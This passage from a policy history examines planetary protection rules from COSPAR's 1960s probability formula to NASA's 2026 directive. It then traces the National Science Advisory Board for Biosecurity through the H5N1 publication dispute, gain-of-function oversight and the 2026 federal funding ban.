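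COSPAR's guidelines have no legal force, yet space agencies have followed them for half a century. All European Space Agency missions have complied, according to the National Academies, and newcomers such as the United Arab Emirates have promised to. One reason is that few countries were sending anything to Mars, and the United States, which sent the most, had largely written the rules. NASA adopted a policy in 1963 and COSPAR followed in 1964. COSPAR also followed NASA in the revisions of 1969 and 1984. The conditions on NASA's help gave other agencies a practical reason to comply, much as the conditions on NIH grants did for biologists.

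Compliance was hard to check, however. Soviet scientists said they had sterilised their Mars landers with heat, radiation and gas, but outsiders could not easily see the evidence, and no inspector had the right to go and look. American tracking showed that early Soviet spacecraft flew straight at their targets and relied on a late manoeuvre to steer unwanted hardware away. If a craft failed before the manoeuvre, uncleaned parts could hit the planet.

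### The formula and the term nobody could measure

In the 1960s the rules limited the probability of contamination, so somebody had to calculate it. Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman published an influential method in 1965. In simplified form it multiplies four quantities:

**chance of contamination ≈ N × P(survival) × P(release) × P(growth)**

N is the number of living microbes on the spacecraft at launch. The other terms are the chances that a given microbe survives the journey, gets off the spacecraft, and multiplies where it lands. The product is strictly an expected number of colonies, but when it is very small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one colony.

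Engineers could estimate N, the number of microbes on a spacecraft, by swabbing its surfaces and counting what grew in the laboratory, and they could test survival in vacuum chambers. Nobody could measure the chance of growth on Mars without putting microbes there, so the Space Science Board's committees kept proposing new values for it as spacecraft sent back data.

Two published spore limits show how much depended on this. COSPAR allows an ordinary Mars lander 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. For a lander that looks for living organisms, it assumes that sterilisation then cuts the number by a factor of 10,000, to 30. To be cautious, suppose that every spore survives and every spore escapes, so that both of those terms equal one. In 1978 a Space Science Board committee put the chance of growth below 1 in 10 billion in the top six centimetres of Martian soil away from the poles,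 below 1 in 100 million deeper down, and below 1 in 10 million at the polar caps. Taking each figure at its upper bound, and using the limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, gives:

| Where the spores land | 300,000 spores | 30 spores |
|---|---|---|
| Top six centimetres | 3 in 100,000: passes | 3 in a billion: passes |
| Deeper soil | 3 in 1,000: fails | 3 in 10 million: passes |
| Polar caps | 3 in 100: fails | 3 in a million: passes |

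Sterilisation is therefore unnecessary in the first row and essential in the third. The difference comes entirely from the chance of growth. The arithmetic was sound, but the committee had to make an educated guess at that chance from what was known about water, temperature and radiation, and the result was only as reliable as the guess.

The limit itself was not much better founded. NASA's present administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in 2026 that COSPAR chose 1 in 10,000 because of what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve at the time. On his account, the limit reflected the available technology more than a judgment about how much risk was acceptable.

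### Viking's oven

NASA's two Viking landers, launched in 1975, carried the first experiments to look for life on another planet. Contamination would have ruined those experiments, so the project's scientists had their own reason to want a sterile spacecraft. Engineers sealed each lander in a protective shell and baked it at 111.7°C for more than 30 hours in a specially built oven. The heat ruled out many ordinary components, influenced the choice of propellant, and required the team to develop a data recorder with metal tape.

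The whole project cost about $6.8 billion in 2018 money, including about $4.4 billion for the landers. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, attributed about 10% of the lander budget to planetary protection. That is roughly $400 million, or around 6% of the project's total. By that estimate, sterilisation was a small share of the mission's cost, though still a large sum.

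Such rules were workable for Viking because one contractor built all the scientific instruments, money was plentiful, and the requirements never changed. Later projects had tight budgets, reused old designs and bought instruments from many suppliers. Viking's life experiments found nothing or were inconclusive. A contaminated spacecraft might have produced a false discovery of life, though nobody can know whether it would have.

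### From probabilities to spore counts

In 1982 NASA reviewed the probabilistic approach. New data kept changing the terms in the equation, and some of them remained very uncertain. It proposed sorting missions into categories instead, according to where they were going and what they would do there. COSPAR agreed in 1984. The categories, with their later refinements, are these:

| Category | Kind of mission | Main requirements |
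|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as some asteroids | None |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination is very unlikely to matter, such as the Moon or Venus | Brief documentation |
| III | Flyby or orbiter at Mars, Europa or Enceladus | Clean assembly, and a path chosen to avoid hitting the body |
| IV | Lander or probe at the same places | Microbe counts and partial sterilisation |
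| V | Return to Earth with samples | None extra from the Moon; strict containment from Mars |

Mars landers fall into three categories. Category IVa covers landers with no instruments to search for living organisms. They may carry up to 300,000 spores in total, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. Category IVb covers landers that do search for life, and IVc covers those entering a "special region", a place where Earth organisms might survive or Martian ones might exist. For IVb and IVc, the team must either reduce the whole lander's count to 30 spores or sterilise the parts that handle the samples or touch the region and keep them clean.

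Spores are tough, dormant forms that some bacteria take when conditions are bad. They are a convenient measure because laboratories can grow and count them, and anything that kills spores will kill most other microbes. To apply the limit of 30, staff count the spores before sterilisation and then calculate how many should remain, using the reduction that the heat is known to achieve.

The spore count was an improvement because a project manager can work towards one without an opinion on Martian biology. Deciding which places counted as special regions still required a guess. In 2006 a Space Studies Board committee concluded that nobody could tell the special parts of Mars from the rest and advised treating the entire planet as special. That would have undone the relaxation for ordinary landers, and NASA and COSPAR wrote a more precise definition instead.

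### Curiosity's drill bits

The Curiosity rover mission is a good test of what the officer could do when a project broke the rules. The officer had approved a procedure that kept the rover's drill bits in a sterile box until it reached Mars. Before the launch in 2011, engineers departed from this procedure by opening the box to fit one of the bits into the drill. They cleaned the bits again.

NASA responded by moving the mission from Category IVc to IVa. The rover could still fly, but only to a site unlikely to support life. The officer's rules therefore had a consequence, though a mild one, whereas most of the Apollo quarantine committee's protests about the open capsule had none. The mission was already two years late and $900 million over budget, and nobody delayed it further so that engineers could restore the sterile box. A restriction on landing sites also makes little difference to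 a mission with no plans to visit a special region.

A study that NASA's Planetary Science Division commissioned in 2013 found problems on the planetary protection side as well. It concluded that the field "does not follow effective systems engineering and management practices", and that the requirements for Curiosity had been unclear and hard to verify. The division was hardly neutral, since it had a mission to defend. But an engineer can easily break an ambiguous rule by accident, and the planetary protection officer then has a weak case for punishing the violation.

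### Who the officer answers to

From 1992 the planetary protection office belonged to the part of NASA that ran the planetary missions, so the officer was checking the work of colleagues whose success depended on launching. NASA dates the office's move to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance to 2017, while the National Academies' history dates it to 2018. The safety office is more independent because its chief advises the administrator directly and runs no missions.

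Under the 2021 requirements, project managers must open their facilities and records to the planetary protection officer, report anything that goes wrong, and let the officer's staff take microbe samples themselves. The officer decides which anomalies to investigate. But the mission directorate assigns each mission its category, and for the most sensitive missions the safety chief must agree, on the officer's recommendation. The officer can create serious difficulties for a careless project but cannot personally veto it.

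Outside advice weakened over the same period. NASA formed a Planetary Protection Advisory Committee in 2000, with members from other federal agencies and foreign space agencies. In 2006 it demoted the committee to a subcommittee of a science panel, and the members complained that they had lost their independence. NASA neglected to renew the membership, and the subcommittee had stopped functioning by 2016. NASA disbanded it in late 2017. The National Academies now has a standing committee that hears from the planetary protection officer and provides some of the outside advice that was lost.

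### Costly relics or cheap insurance?

In a 2018 review, the National Academies concluded that the treaty and COSPAR had worked well so far, but they were more concerned about the future. A 1977 presidential directive governs the approval of experiments that might damage the Earth's environment, and it would require the White House science adviser to approve the return of Martian samples. The National Academies found the directive out of date because it omits agencies that would now have a legitimate role and does not explain clearly how they would work together. They recommended that the White House revise or replace it before samples or astronauts return from Mars.

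NASA then appointed an independent board under Alan Stern, a planetary scientist at the Southwest Research Institute. In October 2019 the board made 34 findings and 43 recommendations. It thought parts of the policy were outdated and wanted NASA to drop most restrictions for much of the Moon, ease them for parts of Mars, and consider separate Martian zones for astrobiology and human exploration. NASA acted on some of these recommendations in 2020, when it issued two interim directives, one loosening the lunar rules and the other dealing with astronauts on Mars.

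Other critics doubt that the rules protect much. The astrobiologists Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in *Nature Geoscience* in 2013 that meteorites have probably carried Earth microbes to Mars many times. They reasoned that if those microbes survived, a few more would make little difference, and if they died, microbes carried by spacecraft would die too. Catharine Conley, then the planetary protection officer, and her predecessor John Rummel defended the rules in the same journal.

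The meteorite argument is fairly persuasive about damage to Mars, but much weaker against the original worry that contamination would spoil tests for life. Even a dead bacterium on a drill can spoil such a test, and a meteorite that landed a billion years ago does not put fresh bacteria next to an instrument.

The complaint about cost also looks weaker in light of recent estimates. Blizovsky (2026), in *Towards Crewed Missions*, an article for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports European Space Agency estimates from April 2026 that planetary protection took up to about 5% of the cost of the mission to land the Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars, and less than 1% for the Trace Gas Orbiter. These figures come from an agency that supports the rules, and they may leave out the cost of delays and of missions nobody proposed because of the rules. But they are in line with Viking's, and 5% is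 a reasonable price for being able to trust the result of a search for life.

The critics have a stronger case on large missions. A lander with 1,000 square metres of surface, at the permitted average of 300 spores per square metre, reaches the total limit of 300,000. A lander with 2,000 square metres would have to average no more than 150 per square metre, although its size does not make any single spore more likely to grow. The count is meaningless for missions with astronauts, because they and their air are full of microbes and no habitat is perfectly sealed.

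### Passengers nobody declared

The process that turns treaty obligations into clean-room procedures assumes that a government agency is flying the mission. When a company flies it, Article VI still makes the government responsible, but in 2018 the National Academies found no American agency with the power to supervise the company after launch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private launches and re-entries but has no authority over what a spacecraft does on or around another world. It is unclear whether the FAA's power over re-entry covers alien microbes.

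The FAA can review a payload before launch. In 2016 it reviewed one for Moon Express, a company planning a lunar landing, and considered public safety, national security and international obligations. John Logsdon, a space policy specialist, called the result "more symbolic than substantive". In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill under which the government would not presume that its treaty obligations applied to companies. The Senate had not acted on the bill when the National Academies published their report.

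Small private payloads had already exposed the problem. In 2011 the Planetary Society, an American non-profit, put a capsule of living microbes on Phobos-Grunt, a Russian mission to a moon of Mars, to see whether they would survive the round trip. NASA's and Europe's planetary protection officers knew about this payload. They met the Russians twice, examined the trajectory and signed documents accepting the plan, though some scientists and lawyers still thought it broke the rules. The spacecraft never left Earth orbit and fell into the Pacific.

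Beresheet, a private Israeli lander, crashed on the Moon in April 2019. That summer the public learned that it had carried thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals known for surviving drought and cold. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, had put them in a miniature library that it sent on the lander. Its founder, Nova Spivack, admitted that the foundation had not told the Israeli team about them. The lander had launched from Florida on an American commercial rocket.

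The tardigrades almost certainly did no harm, because they cannot revive or breed without water. The rules for the Moon do not limit living things and require only that a mission document what it carries. But an inspector can review only what someone declares. If Beresheet had been going to Mars, the same failure to declare the tardigrades could have put living organisms on the surface before any official knew about them. Israel was responsible for the lander and the United States for the foundation, so it is also unclear which government should have asked what was aboard.

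### The 2026 overhaul

In its interim directive on human missions to Mars, NASA accepted that astronauts would inevitably contaminate the planet and that Mars would contaminate them. The directive required the agency to work out how much contamination it could tolerate, list what it did not know, and decide whether to send a robotic mission first. NASA had cancelled the directive by December 2025. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as cancelled in January, with no document devoted to crews in its place.

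Detailed rules for crews did not yet exist. In March, the officer's staff told the National Academies that they would extend the robotic requirements to crewed missions with small changes, and that they hoped to have a draft for internal review in four to six months (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026, *Office of Planetary Protection Update*). The technical standard supporting those requirements already allowed a project to argue its own case for safety instead of meeting a fixed count.

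The robotic requirements were due to expire on 24 September 2026, and NASA does not seem to have announced a renewal or a replacement. Five days after that date, the administrator issued a one-page order, which Cowing (2026) reproduced in full in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. Isaacman told the agency to return immediately to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission and to move from "prescriptive bioburden rules" towards computer models of how microbes escape, travel and survive. Missions that actively search for life keep their existing requirements, which suggests that NASA regards the substance of the old rules as still in force for them. By December 2026, the officer must deliver recommendations for every world that NASA explores.

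Cowing (2026) reported in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* that COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a similar change on the same day. Under the change, a Mars mission could either show that its chance of causing contamination over a 50-year period is no more than 1 in 10,000 or follow the existing spore limits. COSPAR's governing bureau still had to approve it. The two bodies remain close, but COSPAR is adding an option after a year of consultation, while NASA began the switch before completing its own assessment.

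A team of outside experts called M-FORCE is responsible for part of that assessment. NASA asked it to spend September to November re-estimating the chances that microbes escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow on Mars (Cowing, 2026, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*). The eight experts include microbiologists, planetary scientists and a professor of law, and the steering committee consists of NASA staff (Cowing, 2026, *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*). The team met in Cleveland in October. NASA had promised to publish the team's findings after approving them, but does not appear to have done so by early December.

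Models can estimate a lower risk for a very dry landing site, and they make sense for a spacecraft too large for the spore limits. Sixty years of Martian weather and soil data should also make their estimates of survival and transport much better than Sagan's. *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) describes a recent study which concluded that spores spreading from a lander are unlikely to contaminate samples that a later mission tests for life.

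The chance of growth is still the difficult term. In December 2025 the officer's team asked the National Academies' committee for help estimating it and suggested starting with temperature and the availability of water. An earlier attempt to use probabilities had failed. In 2000 NASA adopted a formula for Jupiter's moon Europa that a committee had recommended over the objections of two members. A new committee reviewed the method in 2012 and quickly agreed that it was not scientifically defensible. It proposed a series of yes-or-no questions about the destination instead, but NASA neither adopted the idea nor formally replied. NASA could reduce the problem for Mars by publishing a range for the chance of growth and requiring missions to pass at the pessimistic end.

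A limit for each mission also doesn't cap the total risk. Before 1984 COSPAR's guiding criterion was a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during the whole period of exploration. Ten missions that each just meet the 1 in 10,000 limit would reach that total, and a hundred would bring the chance to about 1%. This hardly mattered when NASA launched a lander every few years, but it would if companies began sending fleets of them. Isaacman writes that NASA aims to "further reduce this threshold", which taken literally means a stricter limit, though the rest of his order is about exploring faster.

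### Paperwork for the Moon

The Moon raises the opposite problem, because its rules now require very little and set no limit on what a mission may bring. NASA regards the search for lunar life as over, so it no longer requires reports on microbes. It does require landing missions to report the gases their engines release, and those going to the poles or to permanently shadowed craters must also list their organic materials. These craters are cold enough to trap passing vapour, and they may preserve a chemical record of the early solar system.

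Even inside the office, some doubt the need for this reporting. Benardini acknowledged in his March slides that the growing number and complexity of lunar missions "are starting to call into question the value and intent of reporting". Projects already hold the data for other purposes, and under one proposal they would report in full once and then report only changes, which seems sensible. A record of exhaust gases is easy to keep but impossible to reconstruct later, so the office should simplify the reporting before it considers abolishing it.

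### Bringing Mars back

Returning samples from Mars would be the first serious test of back contamination rules since Apollo. NASA's requirements make protecting the Earth the highest priority for such a mission. Its designers must seal or sterilise everything that has touched Mars, and the samples count as hazardous until experts have reviewed a safety assessment. Following the lesson of the Apollo capsule, the requirements also call for a containment strategy in the first design review.

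NASA may not use these rules soon. The rover Perseverance has been filling sample tubes on Mars since 2021, but in January 2026 Congress passed a budget that did not support the existing programme to fetch them. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and bring back at least 500 grams of material about three years later. If that schedule holds, the first Martian soil to reach the Earth by spacecraft will land in China. The treaty binds both China and the United States, and COSPAR's policy calls for strict containment, but the Chinese government will decide whether the containment is good enough.

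## The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, 2004 to 2026

The RAC and the planetary protection office guarded against accidents rather than deliberate misuse. Attitudes to misuse changed in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to US senators and news organisations. The letters killed five people and infected another 17 (Begley and Morgan, Reuters, July 2014).

The health department created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, after the 2001 anthrax attacks. The board was set up to address dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate work whose results someone else could misapply to cause serious harm, rather than to prevent attacks of that kind. In 2004 nobody had traced an attack to such research. Investigators traced the anthrax to an Army laboratory in Maryland, with the help of DNA analysis by Paul Keim, a microbiologist at Northern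 Arizona University who later served on the board. The attacker needed a supply of a dangerous bacterium, and nobody has shown that published research played any part.

There was a plausible mechanism for harm, however. In 2001 scientists reported creating a strain of mousepox, a disease of mice, that could defeat vaccines. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the resulting worry that terrorists might apply the same approach to smallpox, a related virus that kills people.

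### A board that waits to be asked

A National Academies committee led by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the board in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The committee listed seven classes of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a disease more contagious. It proposed that the existing local biosafety committees and the RAC review them, and that a new national board of scientists and security experts provide advice. The committee relied mainly on scientists to police themselves, because the materials and skills of biology had already spread too widely for any government to restrict them.

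The government created the board but did not assign the RAC to screen experiments for misuse. The board therefore had a national remit but no regular flow of proposals to examine.

The board's charter, on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, lets the health secretary appoint up to 25 voting members. At least eight departments and offices, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, send non-voting representatives. The board gives technical advice on biosafety and biosecurity "at the request of the United States Government". It does not approve or reject experiments, and universities and journals do not have to follow its advice.

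The board first met in June 2005. Within months, the health secretary asked for its opinion on government scientists' reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, shortly before the journal *Science* was due to publish the work. The board supported publication, but nobody had asked it whether the scientists should do the experiment.

In 2007 the board proposed a general system of oversight. It defined dual-use research of concern and adapted the Fink committee's list to name seven kinds of result that should prompt a review. The government took almost five years to turn this into policy, and by then the board was in a public argument about two papers on bird flu.

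### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people, usually those who have handled poultry. About 60% of patients with confirmed infections up to 2011 had died, although doctors had probably missed many mild cases. The virus did not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two research groups reported that they had altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led the group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH had helped fund both projects.

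Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group submitted to *Nature*. The US government referred both manuscripts to the board that autumn. In December NIH announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this advice, but the editors agreed to wait while the government tried to design a system for sending the missing details to scientists who needed them.

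In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted until January 2013. It is the best evidence that the board could change what scientists did, because no law required them to stop. But the researchers had also seen the public's anger and may have feared that governments would impose something worse.

The World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012, among them Fouchier, Kawaoka, editors from the two journals and Keim, then the board's acting chairman. Many participants were flu specialists. Most of the group concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing censored versions quickly. They could not see how to decide who should receive the secret details, or how to deliver them in time to be useful.

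The government then asked the board to review revised versions of both papers. At the end of March its members voted 18–0 in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12–6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further changes. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his final manuscript abroad. The Dutch official who granted it was the only official who could legally have stopped publication.

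### Why the board changed its mind

The members who changed their votes had some new evidence. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early accounts had suggested. Officials also briefed the board privately on the security risks and the value of the research for tracking the virus in nature. Michael Osterholm, a board member and epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter to NIH that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication.

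Those who wanted to withhold the details argued that someone with bad intentions could follow them and start a pandemic that might kill millions. They also worried that another laboratory might repeat the work with weaker precautions. They argued that few people needed the exact methods and that those people could obtain them privately.

Supporters of publication answered that scientists monitoring the virus in birds needed to know which changes to look for. Editors, reviewers and officials had already seen the manuscripts, and a skilled laboratory could have worked out much of the detail from the general conclusions. Export law and freedom-of-information law made it difficult for the US government to share the papers with only some people. Countries that supplied virus samples to international laboratories might also stop cooperating if Americans kept the results to themselves.

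The December advice was sensible as a temporary measure, because an editor can release a withheld paper later but cannot take back a published one. By March the choice was harder, because if nobody could run a system of restricted access, cutting the papers would have kept the details from public health laboratories without reliably keeping them from anyone else. That seems to justify the second decision for Kawaoka's paper and probably for Fouchier's, though the six dissenters had a reasonable case that the government had given up on restricted access too easily.

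Later evidence has not settled the dispute about benefits. GAO examined literature from 2019 to 2024 and found five sources that discussed the two flu studies. Two considered the discovery significant because it identified changes that could allow the natural virus to spread more easily among people. A critic argued in the journal *mBio* in 2023 that such studies had not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug. Both statements can be true, since knowing what to watch for in nature may be useful even if it doesn't produce a medicine.

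NIH had funded the work, and the researchers had finished it, before anyone consulted the board. Withholding the papers could have reduced the risk that somebody would copy the experiments, but not the risk that the altered viruses already in Rotterdam and Wisconsin would escape. Only a review before funding could have reduced both risks, and the Fink committee had recommended earlier review eight years before.

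The government moved in that direction while the argument continued. In March 2012 it told its funding agencies to review dual-use research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. In February 2013 it released two more documents on research with dangerous pathogens, including H5N1, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* in *The Scientist*. One set out how the health department would decide whether to fund experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

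### Long silences and a dismissal

The board's web page lists no meetings between November 2012 and October 2014. The list is incomplete, because it omits the March 2012 session at which members voted on the flu papers. But in July 2014 Fred Upton, who chaired the House committee responsible for health, asked why the board had not met in years.

He had good reason to ask, because investigators had just found serious safety failures at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the government's main public health laboratory. Its staff had mishandled anthrax samples. They had also accidentally contaminated samples of a mild bird flu strain with a deadly one and sent them to an agriculture laboratory, where the virus killed every chicken exposed to it.

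On a Sunday night, two days after the CDC released its findings, NIH emailed 11 of the board's 23 members that their service was ending. "This may come as welcome news!" wrote Mary Groesch, the board's executive director. Two of the 11 told Begley and Morgan that they had received no warning. The 11 included Keim and almost everyone else who had dealt with the bird flu papers. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who was also dismissed, called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory".

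NIH said that federal committees routinely rotate their members and that it had already renewed these members' terms several times. That fairly explains why they had to leave eventually, but not why NIH replaced nearly half the board at once, during a safety crisis, when it could have staggered the departures. The charter now provides for overlapping terms of up to four years.

The gap before the dismissals attracted the most attention, but the meeting list contains longer ones:

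| Period with no listed meeting | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 to October 2014 | 23 months | Safety failures at the CDC; NIH dismisses 11 members |
| May 2017 to January 2020 | 32 months | The health department starts a new system for reviewing risky research |
| January 2020 to February 2022 | 25 months | The COVID-19 pandemic |
| November 2024 to at least September 2026 | 21 months or more | The government halts some research and writes a new policy |

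The charter anticipates about three meetings a year. The board lists 28 from June 2005 to September 2026, or about four every three years. A committee that meets when officials want advice will naturally have quiet periods, but during some of them an outside body could have asked officials uncomfortable questions.

### The funding pause and the advice of 2016

In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that scientists expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that can cause severe lung disease. These experiments were a small part of gain-of-function research, a term for any work that gives an organism a new or enhanced trait. The White House asked the board to recommend how officials should judge future proposals for such experiments. The board held six listed meetings between October 2014 and May 2016.

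Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, had tried to estimate the risk of an accident. From laboratory records, they assumed about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-containment laboratory. They gave each infection with a highly contagious flu virus a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak that nobody could control. For one laboratory working for one year, the chance of causing a pandemic was then:

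**0.002 × 0.05 = 0.01%, up to 0.002 × 0.60 = 0.12%**

Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a total chance of 1% to 11%. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had much better safeguards than average, and his own estimate was lower by a factor of more than a million.

Nobody could test either estimate directly. Lipsitch and Inglesby probably overstated the danger for the best laboratories, because their infection rate came from many kinds of work. But Fouchier's estimate is so low that it allows almost no chance of people doing something unexpected. CDC staff had just shipped a deadly flu virus without knowing it, and no calculation based on filters and protective suits would have included that mistake. Even the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is a serious risk if an accident could kill millions of people.

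In May 2016 the board advised that most gain-of-function research needed no extra oversight. The exception was a small group of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, which the board called gain-of-function research of concern. It recommended that a panel with a range of expertise review these experiments before the government funded them, and that some receive no funding because the benefits could not justify the danger.

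This was probably the board's most effective work. The White House issued similar guidance in January 2017. That December, thirteen years after the Fink report, the health department adopted a system for reviewing dangerous experiments before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause.

### Four projects in seven years

Under the 2017 system, a funding agency such as NIH decides whether a proposal might create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. If so, it refers the proposal to a group in the health department, which weighs the risks and benefits and considers whether the researchers can work safely.

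According to GAO, NIH referred four projects to the group from 2018 to July 2025. Researchers modified three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. This is a better record than critics of the system usually acknowledge.

But four is very few compared with the roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects NIH supported each year that involved agents covered by the dual-use policies. Most of these would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, so NIH did not need to refer them all. Still, NIH had to decide which ones to refer, and it had an interest in keeping its own research programme moving.

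The count also leaves out some of the system's influence. A committee at the NIH institute that funds most of this work tells researchers when a proposal would need the department's review. They can then accept the review, remove the risky part or submit something else. The four do not include experiments that scientists drop at this stage. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happens often, because the health department's agencies share the results of many risk reviews with other officials but not with the public.

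GAO recommended in January 2026 that the department publish the number of projects it supports, the conclusions of its reviews and the precautions researchers take. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. It had not acted on GAO's 2023 recommendations, including one to define its terms more clearly so that agencies would refer proposals consistently. GAO has also long wanted a single federal body to assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but none existed as of December 2025.

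### Has the harm happened?

COVID-19 made it much harder to say whether the hazard the board was created to address was still hypothetical. GAO found no source that identified an accident, illness or outbreak as the definite result of gain-of-function research of concern. Of the eight specialists it interviewed, seven knew of no definite case, though one of the seven thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. The eighth believed gain-of-function research had caused it "beyond a reasonable doubt".

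Nobody has traced the COVID-19 pandemic to an experiment as investigators traced the anthrax to Maryland, so the harm does not count as demonstrated. But a laboratory origin is more than speculation, because a laboratory in Wuhan studied related viruses and laboratory infections happen. The US government had paid for some research there that altered bat viruses, and NIH had decided that this work did not need department-level review. Those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so the US-funded work is unlikely to be the source, even if the pandemic did begin in the laboratory. The episode still showed that reviewers who see only the projects a funding agency sends them cannot reassure people about the rest.

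The benefits are just as disputed. Seven of GAO's eight specialists agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the group split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said it had been used to test whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. A sceptic answered that companies develop medicines against diseases found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation created in a laboratory may never appear outside it.

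### The 2023 report and the rules it led to

In early 2020, the government asked the board to review the whole system, but the pandemic interrupted the work. The board approved its recommendations in January 2023, and NIH published them in March as *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*. The board wanted to merge the dual-use rules with the 2017 review system. It also wanted reviewers under that system to consider any experiment that might produce a pandemic pathogen, even if the original microbe was fairly mild, and to stop automatically exempting work on vaccines or disease surveillance.

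Many virologists feared that such broad rules would delay useful research on ordinary viruses. In May 2024, the White House issued a policy that covered more experiments than before but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Under the policy, institutions and funding agencies would review a wide group of dual-use experiments, and departments would review those that might create a pandemic pathogen.

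Writing in the *New York Times*, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found unusual agreement about the policy among people who had argued about this research for more than a decade. Most of them could accept the rules. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus, but complained that the government would still tell the public little about what it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

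The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health thought the wording was so vague that it could cover studies that were not very risky, while Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

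NIH suspended projects in June. In September 2026, the Chinese news site Huxiu carried a report that put the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but its prominence on a list of pandemic threats is surprising because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

The replacement policy missed its deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". He complained that the administration had promised firm restrictions and not delivered them. Other scientists, by contrast, were worried because their experiments had stopped and nobody could tell them which rules would eventually apply.

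### From review to prohibition

The U.S. government finally replaced the 2024 rules with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy is dated 20 July 2026, but the White House released it on 28 July, according to Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-science research in countries of concern or with foreign institutions and individuals of concern. It does not replace the NIH Guidelines, for which NIH is preparing a separate biosafety policy.

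Research counts as dangerous if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's effect, creating resistance to treatment and reconstructing an extinct pathogen.

These seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven in the government's 2012 policy on dual-use research, which drew on the board's 2007 report. The government has kept the board's list and changed what happens to research that falls on it:

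| Policy | Research covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 | Seven outcomes, for 15 listed agents and toxins | The institution and funding agency review the risk and plan precautions |
| Review system of 2017 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | A department-level group reviews the proposal before funding |
| Policy of 2024 | A wider group of agents and experiments | Institutions, agencies or departments review it, depending on the risk |
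| Policy of 2026 | Nearly the same seven outcomes, for any biological agent, if society could suffer serious harm | No federal funding |

A list designed to help reviewers spot possible risks is a poor basis for a ban. In 2012 it was reasonable to give extra scrutiny to every experiment on a listed microbe that might create drug resistance, because most of those experiments would pass. The new policy relies on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" to separate forbidden experiments from harmless ones. The definition includes effects on health, farming, trade, national security and the environment. Under a footnote, officials should also weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, but the policy gives no method for doing so.

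The ban also covers reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, the kind of work the board supported publishing in 2005. Jeffrey Taubenberger, who led the team that sequenced the virus's genes, now represents NIH on the board as acting director of its infectious disease institute.

### A ban on organisms that do not exist

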